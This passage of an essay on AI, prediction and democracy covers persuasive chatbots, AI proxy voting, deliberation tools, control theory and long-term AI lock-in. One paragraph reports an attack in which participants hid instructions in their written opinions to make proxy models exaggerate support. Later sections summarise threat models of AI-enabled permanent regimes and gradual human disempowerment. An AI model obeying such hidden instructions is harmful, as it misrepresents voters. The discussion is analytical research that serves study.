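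The result is different again when both sides persuade. Suppose 1,000 voters each have a 50% chance of choosing A. A's chatbot talks to a random half of them and raises their chance to 60%, while B's chatbot talks to the other half and lowers theirs to 40%. A's expected total is still 500 votes. A forecaster who knows which chatbot each voter spoke to can predict 60% of the votes correctly, but one who doesn't know is still right only half the time. If both chatbots talk to everyone and their effects cancel, the voters are as unpredictable as before.

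In practice, the effects may not cancel out. Someone who hears opposing claims might trust neither side, or might remember the more recent claims better. Because the effects fade, a campaign that reaches voters in the last week could beat an equally persuasive rival that reached them months earlier. Hackenburg and colleagues tested one persuader at a time, so their experiments can't show how opposing campaigns interact.

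They consider who would gain. If only one side can afford the best system, that side has an advantage. If both sides can use it, power could shift to the company that supplies it, which can decide what positions its models can be used to promote. Cheap persuasion might also help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents.

### Writing with the same assistant

A system can also reduce variety without trying to persuade or predict anyone. Millions of people now ask a few language models for ideas and wording, and similar suggestions could make their work more alike.

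Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser tested this with short stories in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). They asked about 300 people to write eight-sentence stories and let some of them see story ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged the stories by writers who could see these ideas to be more creative on average, but those stories were also more similar to one another.

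The effect depends on the model. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, 2023) compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with a basic language model, or with a version trained on human feedback. Only the version trained on feedback made the essays significantly more alike. The similarity came mainly from the model's text, while the parts people wrote themselves remained as varied as before. This suggests that a model may make people's writing more similar without changing how they think.

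Other evidence suggests that an assistant can also change opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, and they leaned towards that side both in their posts and in a survey afterwards.

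All three experiments were short, so they can't show whether years of using the same assistant would make a population's opinions converge. People also use assistants differently, and two voters who each ask for the best case for their own party may end up disagreeing more.

Even if opinions converged, elections might not become easier to forecast. When millions of people rely on one assistant, a change to it could be a shared shock that influences all of them at once. If an update made users slightly more favourable to one party, the campaign might misjudge the total even though each voter had become more like her neighbours.

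### Does prediction impose order on people?

In *The Impossibility of Automating Ambiguity*, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that people are inherently unpredictable, drawing on research that treats them as active, constantly changing and inseparable from their social surroundings. In her view, machine-learning systems impose order and stability on behaviour that has neither when they sort people into categories and forecast what they will do. She adds that the patterns these systems find are often just social conventions and stereotypes, so their predictions are both wrong and harmful to people at the margins of society.

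Imposing order on people could mean describing them as more orderly than they are or making them more orderly. There is strong evidence for the first. Digital twins vary less than the people they copy and make groups look more uniform than they are. Peng and colleagues' twins were also less accurate for lower-paid and less educated people, which fits Birhane's concern about who bears the errors. Reward models also overstate how orderly people are when they record a hard choice as random error.

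The evidence that systems make people more predictable is much weaker. Recommenders have done so in simulations, but only when the simulated users were easy to influence. Feeds on real platforms have slightly changed some opinions, and the effect on X made one of those opinions harder to predict. Persuasive chatbots left many firm opponents giving uncertain answers. Shared writing assistants come closest to what Birhane describes, because they made people's writing more uniform, though not necessarily their views.

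Her claim that people are inherently unpredictable is too strong if it covers all behaviour, since people's whereabouts and many of their survey answers are fairly easy to predict. It is more convincing for unformed preferences and for choices that depend on arguments nobody has made yet. A system that assigns a fixed preference to someone who hasn't formed one is wrong about that person, even if it predicts their next answer well.

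A prediction can be wrong when it is made and still impose order, because people may later conform to it and make it right. Suppose the campaign wrongly classifies our voter as someone who never votes, and so never sends her a leaflet or a canvasser. If she would have voted after a visit but stays at home without one, the prediction will look correct in the campaign's records. Her opinions haven't changed, and the campaign has no reason to look for its mistake.

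## Replacing voters, or governing without predicting them

Officials still have to count our voter's ballot if she turns up, however badly a campaign has misjudged her. Some researchers would let software vote for her instead, based on predictions of what she wants. Other systems may not need to predict her, either because they can correct their mistakes as they go or because they no longer depend on what people choose.

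### Ballots as bottlenecks

In *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks*, the technologist Bruce Schneier describes a ballot as a channel that loses information, an idea he developed with the AI researcher Tantum Collins. A restaurant offers a few dozen dishes because its cooks can't discuss dinner with every customer. An election similarly reduces a voter's many opinions to a choice between a few parties. Choosing one of four parties conveys no more information than two yes/no answers, while conveying a ranking of 67 policy proposals would take at least 315 such answers.

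Schneier imagines a device that knows a voter's views and continually votes in her name on issues large and small. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* says that with such proxies, ballots could offer more than two options and would not have to wait for election day. Schneier calls the idea science fiction for now. He also worries about giving software such intimate data, and thinks people must still deliberate.

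Perfect proxies would not settle every question either. If they could vote on any combination of policies, majority cycles would probably become more common, because parties would no longer narrow the options first.

### Predicting choices between policies

César Hidalgo proposed a version of this idea in 2018, called augmented democracy. Each citizen would train a software agent to represent her on individual policies. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) tested whether language models could make the predictions these agents would need. The study used 8,719 choices that 267 volunteers made during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Each choice was between two of 67 proposals from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro, such as curbing tax evasion or privatising more state companies.

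The researchers fine-tuned six models on data from half of the volunteers and used them to predict the choices of the other half. The best model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models also usually did better than assuming that left-wing voters always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. That assumption can't predict a choice between two proposals from the same candidate, but the models were still right 65–77% of the time in those cases.

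These models were not yet personal proxies, because they were given only each test volunteer's demographics and political leaning. They would have cast the same votes for our voter as for anyone else who matched her on both. They were better at filling gaps in a small survey. The choices of 5% of the volunteers explained about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with the whole group. Adding the models' predictions for some of the others raised this to about 75%.

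All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives, and graduates better than non-graduates. Unequal errors like these can change a result. Suppose 48% of voters support a proposal. If the proxies vote correctly for 75% of supporters and 75% of opponents, the proposal gets 49% and still loses. If they vote correctly for 80% of supporters and 70% of opponents, it gets 54% and passes, although the proxies' overall accuracy is almost the same.

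Some models also changed their answers when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. Gudiño and colleagues conclude that language models are not ready to run such a system. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones given fuller records would probably do better, as the tests of digital twins suggest.

### A live trial of AI delegates

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI delegates join discussions for their users. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on her views, and then takes part while she is away. It writes an opinion for her, can propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks the proposals. A voting rule picks the winner. By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, which had taken part in 140 discussions.

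Agents that relied on their notes wrote more similar opinions than agents that had first interviewed their users on the topic. The average similarity between two opinions in the same discussion, where 1 means identical, was 0.745 for opinions written from notes and 0.649 for those written after interviews. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same four words. Longer notes did not make the opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the models were giving their own usual views instead of their users'. However, the comparison includes only 33 opinions based on topic interviews, and people willing to be interviewed may hold more unusual views.

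Users could correct anything their agents wrote, but only 8 of the 91 who submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. A voter who doesn't have time to study hundreds of policies probably won't check how her agent voted on each of them.

Someone must also decide whether a proxy should vote as the voter would or for what it predicts would be best for her in the long run. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) gives an example in which the same model's vote for the same person changed between these two instructions. Proxies are also open to attack. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, studies participants who hide instructions to the software in their written opinions to make it exaggerate support for one side. The attack's success depended on how opinion was divided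 and on the rhetoric the attacker used.

### Predictions that people can reject

Predictions are less risky when they only help to draft options that people then judge for themselves. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, used a language model to summarise the views of 100 Americans on abortion in five statements:

1. The model drafts statements from people's written answers and predicts how each person would rate each one.
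2. The process picks the statement with the highest predicted rating from its 20th-keenest supporter.
3. It assigns that statement to its 20 keenest supporters and sets them aside.
4. It repeats these steps with everyone who remains.

If the predictions were perfect, this would guarantee that no large group with a shared view is ignored. Whenever at least 20 people would all give some statement a certain rating or higher, at least one of them would be assigned a statement they rate at least that highly.

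The actual predictions missed by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. Fish and colleagues then showed the five statements to 100 new people and matched each person to one statement; 84 said theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The statements describe what Americans think, which doesn't determine what the law should be.

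Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, looks for a statement that a whole group can accept. Each member writes an opinion, and a language model drafts many group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule uses those predictions to pick the best. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) calls this a simulated election. Members then rank the leading statements themselves, criticise the winner and rank revised versions. If the machine mispredicts somebody's ranking, it may leave out a good statement, but members can still reject a bad one.

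In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the machine with 5,734 participants, including a representative sample of the UK population. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The lead was modest, but the machine took seconds rather than the minutes mediators needed. Groups that used it also became less divided, unlike groups that talked without a mediator.

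But agreement may be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports the critic Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas himself did not make consensus its goal. Low and colleagues found a practical version of this problem when they compared ten ways of producing a group statement, using language models as judges. The statements that best represented the agents tended to be vague, while the one most useful to a policymaker represented them somewhat less well.

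### Innerarity's objection

Daniel Innerarity thinks that algorithms could not make political decisions for people, however much data they had. In *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024), a report for UNESCO, he accepts that algorithms can help governments process information and pursue goals, but argues that politics is largely about choosing the goals, which algorithms cannot do. When people disagree about what a situation means or what matters in it, there is no agreed score to optimise. He told ECLAC (2024), the UN's economic commission for Latin America, that a machine can make a decision if it has enough data and a clear objective, but that people have to make it if the problem is ambiguous.

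He particularly objects to what he calls a "democracy of recommendations", in which a government infers what people want from their digital traces, as an online shop does. In an interview for UOC's *Common sense is the great difference between human and artificial intelligence*, he says that what people want depends on what they say they want. Our voter may watch cookery videos every evening and still want the government to spend money on buses. If the government relies on her viewing history, she also loses the chance to reconsider her habits and vote against them.

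The argument is about authority and doesn't show that votes are unpredictable. A lawyer may be able to predict how a court will read an ambiguous law even if no fact makes that reading correct. Similarly, a forecaster might predict that the city will choose buses over a clinic without knowing which is better. Ambiguity makes a vote harder to predict only if it leaves voters undecided or open to new arguments.

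Innerarity also understates what current systems can do. A language model can propose goals, and the Habermas Machine drafts positions that nobody in the group had written. His stronger point is that a proposal has no democratic authority until people adopt it.

### Why a predictable vote can still bind

A vote can work like a signature on a lease. Even if a landlord is 99% sure that a tenant will renew, he can't charge her for next year until she signs, because only her signature commits her. A vote authorises a government to act, and the voter is free to change her mind until she casts it.

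The losing side in an election can also check the result by watching officials count the ballots and demanding a recount. If a model supplied the votes, the losers would have to trust its data, its training and whoever controls it. Candidates would have a reason to influence the model's owner instead of persuading voters.

The best defence of proxies is that a voter could authorise one in advance, as shareholders do. Its votes would then bind because she had appointed it, even when it predicted her choice wrongly. That seems acceptable if she can inspect its votes and dismiss it. If few people ever check, as on Low and colleagues' website, the authorisation exists mostly in name.

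So far, voters have shown little interest in electing AI. In the Japanese city of Tama, a candidate who promised to let AI run the city won 4,013 votes in 2018, but an AI candidacy won only 516 in 2022, according to Gudiño and colleagues. *How Artificial Intelligence Is Rewiring Democracy* describes a 2024 candidate for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, who promised to leave every decision to an AI and came fourth with 3% of the vote. These candidates offered one AI for everybody, so their results don't show how people would feel about having their own AI proxies.

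### Control without a forecast

A government can control many of the things voters do without replacing or predicting them. It can use feedback control, which means repeatedly measuring a result and correcting it, as a thermostat does with temperature without needing a forecast. This works on crowds too. Singapore, for example, regularly reviews traffic speeds and adjusts its road charges to keep cars moving.

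Suppose a city wants 1,000 cars an hour on a bridge, and 1,400 are using it. Each week it raises the toll by 10 pence for every 100 cars above the target, or lowers it at the same rate if traffic is below the target. If every 10 pence deters 50 cars, traffic falls to 1,200, then 1,100, then 1,050. The city never learns which drivers will stay at home, but it does need a rough idea of how strongly drivers react. If every 10 pence deterred 250 cars, traffic would drop to 400, rebound to 1,900 and keep swinging more widely.

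Feedback works only if mistakes show up early enough to correct. It suits a toll that a government can revise every week better than an election campaign, which can't rerun the vote if it loses.

Buffers and insurance work when correction would come too late. Election officials who print a ballot for every registered voter won't run out, whatever the turnout. An insurer that covers 10,000 homes, each with a 1% chance of a fire, can expect about 100 fires and will rarely see more than 130. It can plan from that distribution without knowing which homes will burn. The exception is a shared shock, such as a wildfire that burns thousands of homes at once, for which the insurer needs larger reserves or insurance of its own.

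### How many responses does control require?

The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby gave a general limit on control in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), which he called the law of requisite variety. In its simplest form, a regulator that wants a single outcome needs as many different responses as there are disturbances to counter. The table shows the temperature of a room in three kinds of weather:

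| Weather | Heating on | Both off | Cooling on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 20° | 10° | 0° |
| Mild | 30° | 20° | 10° |
| Hot | 40° | 30° | 20° |

With all three responses, the regulator can always keep the room at 20 degrees. Without cooling, the best it can do in hot weather is 30. More generally, if each response leads to a different outcome in each kind of weather, then

number of different outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

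With three kinds of weather and two responses, the answer is at least 1.5, so there must be at least two outcomes.

A million people can disturb a plan in far more ways than the weather can, but the law applies only to the differences that matter to the goal. A tax office that wants a certain total doesn't need a separate response to every late payer, since one reminder letter may be enough. A government that wants nobody to criticise it has a much harder task, because people can switch from speeches to jokes, songs or blank sheets of paper, and censors need a response to each.

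A government can get round this limit in two ways. It can reduce the disturbances, for instance by banning meetings, or it can add responses by hiring more police and informers. But these employees may make mistakes, sympathise with the critics or refuse orders. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. Software that could watch everyone and respond to each person would provide a much greater variety of responses while relying on fewer employees.

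### When outcomes stop depending on people

Human unpredictability limits a ruler only while the ruler depends on human choices. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do all the relevant work at least as well as people could end this dependence and make lock-in possible, in which a society's institutions or values stay fixed for a very long time. Past regimes changed partly because rulers died, successors disagreed and officials lost faith. An institution run by AI could store its goals digitally, restore its systems from earlier copies if they drifted, and staff its police and army with loyal software.

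An institution can preserve information extremely well by keeping several digital copies and repairing any damaged ones at each check. If each copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between checks, a majority of three independent copies will be wrong about once in 3,400 checks, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that such an institution could feasibly pursue its goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if it were strong enough to defeat any threat. They don't claim that this will happen.

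The condition about strength is hard to meet. Rival powers could attack the institution or outgrow it, so it would need either overwhelming superiority or an agreement among the world's main powers. While it was being built, the institution would also depend on engineers, soldiers and voters who could still resist.

Copying doesn't protect against a mistake that all five copies share, because a majority vote among them will preserve it. The institution would also have to apply its goals to situations its founders never imagined. Restoring an original AI adviser might show how that adviser would interpret the goals, but if the founders had no view on the matter, there would be no intention to recover. The institution might last but with different policies from those its founders would have chosen.

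People could also lose influence without anyone planning it, as Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles one by one, that need weakens. A government that raised most of its revenue from automated companies would have less reason to keep our voter healthy, educated or content. She might still vote as unpredictably as ever, but elected politicians would have less power over the economy.

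Kulveit and colleagues think these changes would reinforce one another, since companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to influence governments and culture. Competition would be enough to cause the changes, without any AI rebelling, if companies and countries that kept people in charge fell behind those that didn't.

One objection is that democracies already look after many people who neither work nor fight. Pensioners have a lot of political influence because they vote, and citizens who controlled the government could tax automated companies and share the proceeds. But these democracies still depend on workers, most of whom expect to retire, so pensioners' influence may not show what would happen if hardly anyone worked. Another objection is that AI systems that faithfully served their users would warn them and help them organise. That might work if people acted early,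 though each company or country could still fear falling behind if it acted alone.

Both arguments concern a world that doesn't exist yet, so nobody has been able to test them. Rivalry between powers makes a permanent worldwide regime harder to establish, but it also gives each power a reason to replace people faster.

### The value of unpredictable votes

Where votes still decide who governs, their unpredictability can protect people against entrenched power. The political scientist Adam Przeworski argued in *Democracy and the Market* (1991) that parties accept defeat partly because they might win later. A party with a 30% chance at each of the next five elections has an 83% chance of winning at least once, if the elections are independent. With a 1% chance each time, the figure is about 5%, and the party has much less reason to accept defeat.

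Unpredictability also makes elections harder to rig in advance. Suppose 1,000 voters are evenly split between two parties, and the governing party divides them into ten districts of 100. If it knows exactly how everyone will vote, it can put 51 of its supporters in each of nine districts and win all nine. If each voter instead has a 10% chance of switching sides, it will win each of those districts only slightly more than half the time. It could lose most of them at once in a small national swing.

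Unpredictable votes also have drawbacks. Companies may delay investment when they don't know what the next government will do, and a new government may abandon a half-built railway. In *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2016), Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis found that unexpected rises in uncertainty about US policy tended to precede falls in investment, output and employment. Elections are only one source of that uncertainty, and a weakening economy can itself make policy less certain, so these results don't show how much harm unpredictable votes do.

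Random votes would have these drawbacks without much benefit. If a coin toss chose the government, nobody could predict the winner, but no government would have a reason to perform well. Voters who reliably removed corrupt governments would be more predictable and give better protection. Voters restrain a government because they can remove it for what it does and it can't arrange the result beforehand.

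A country could therefore reduce some of the costs while keeping elections open, for example by requiring a two-thirds majority to cancel a railway once construction has begun. But a government that expected to lose an election could use the same rule to protect its favourite projects from its successor.
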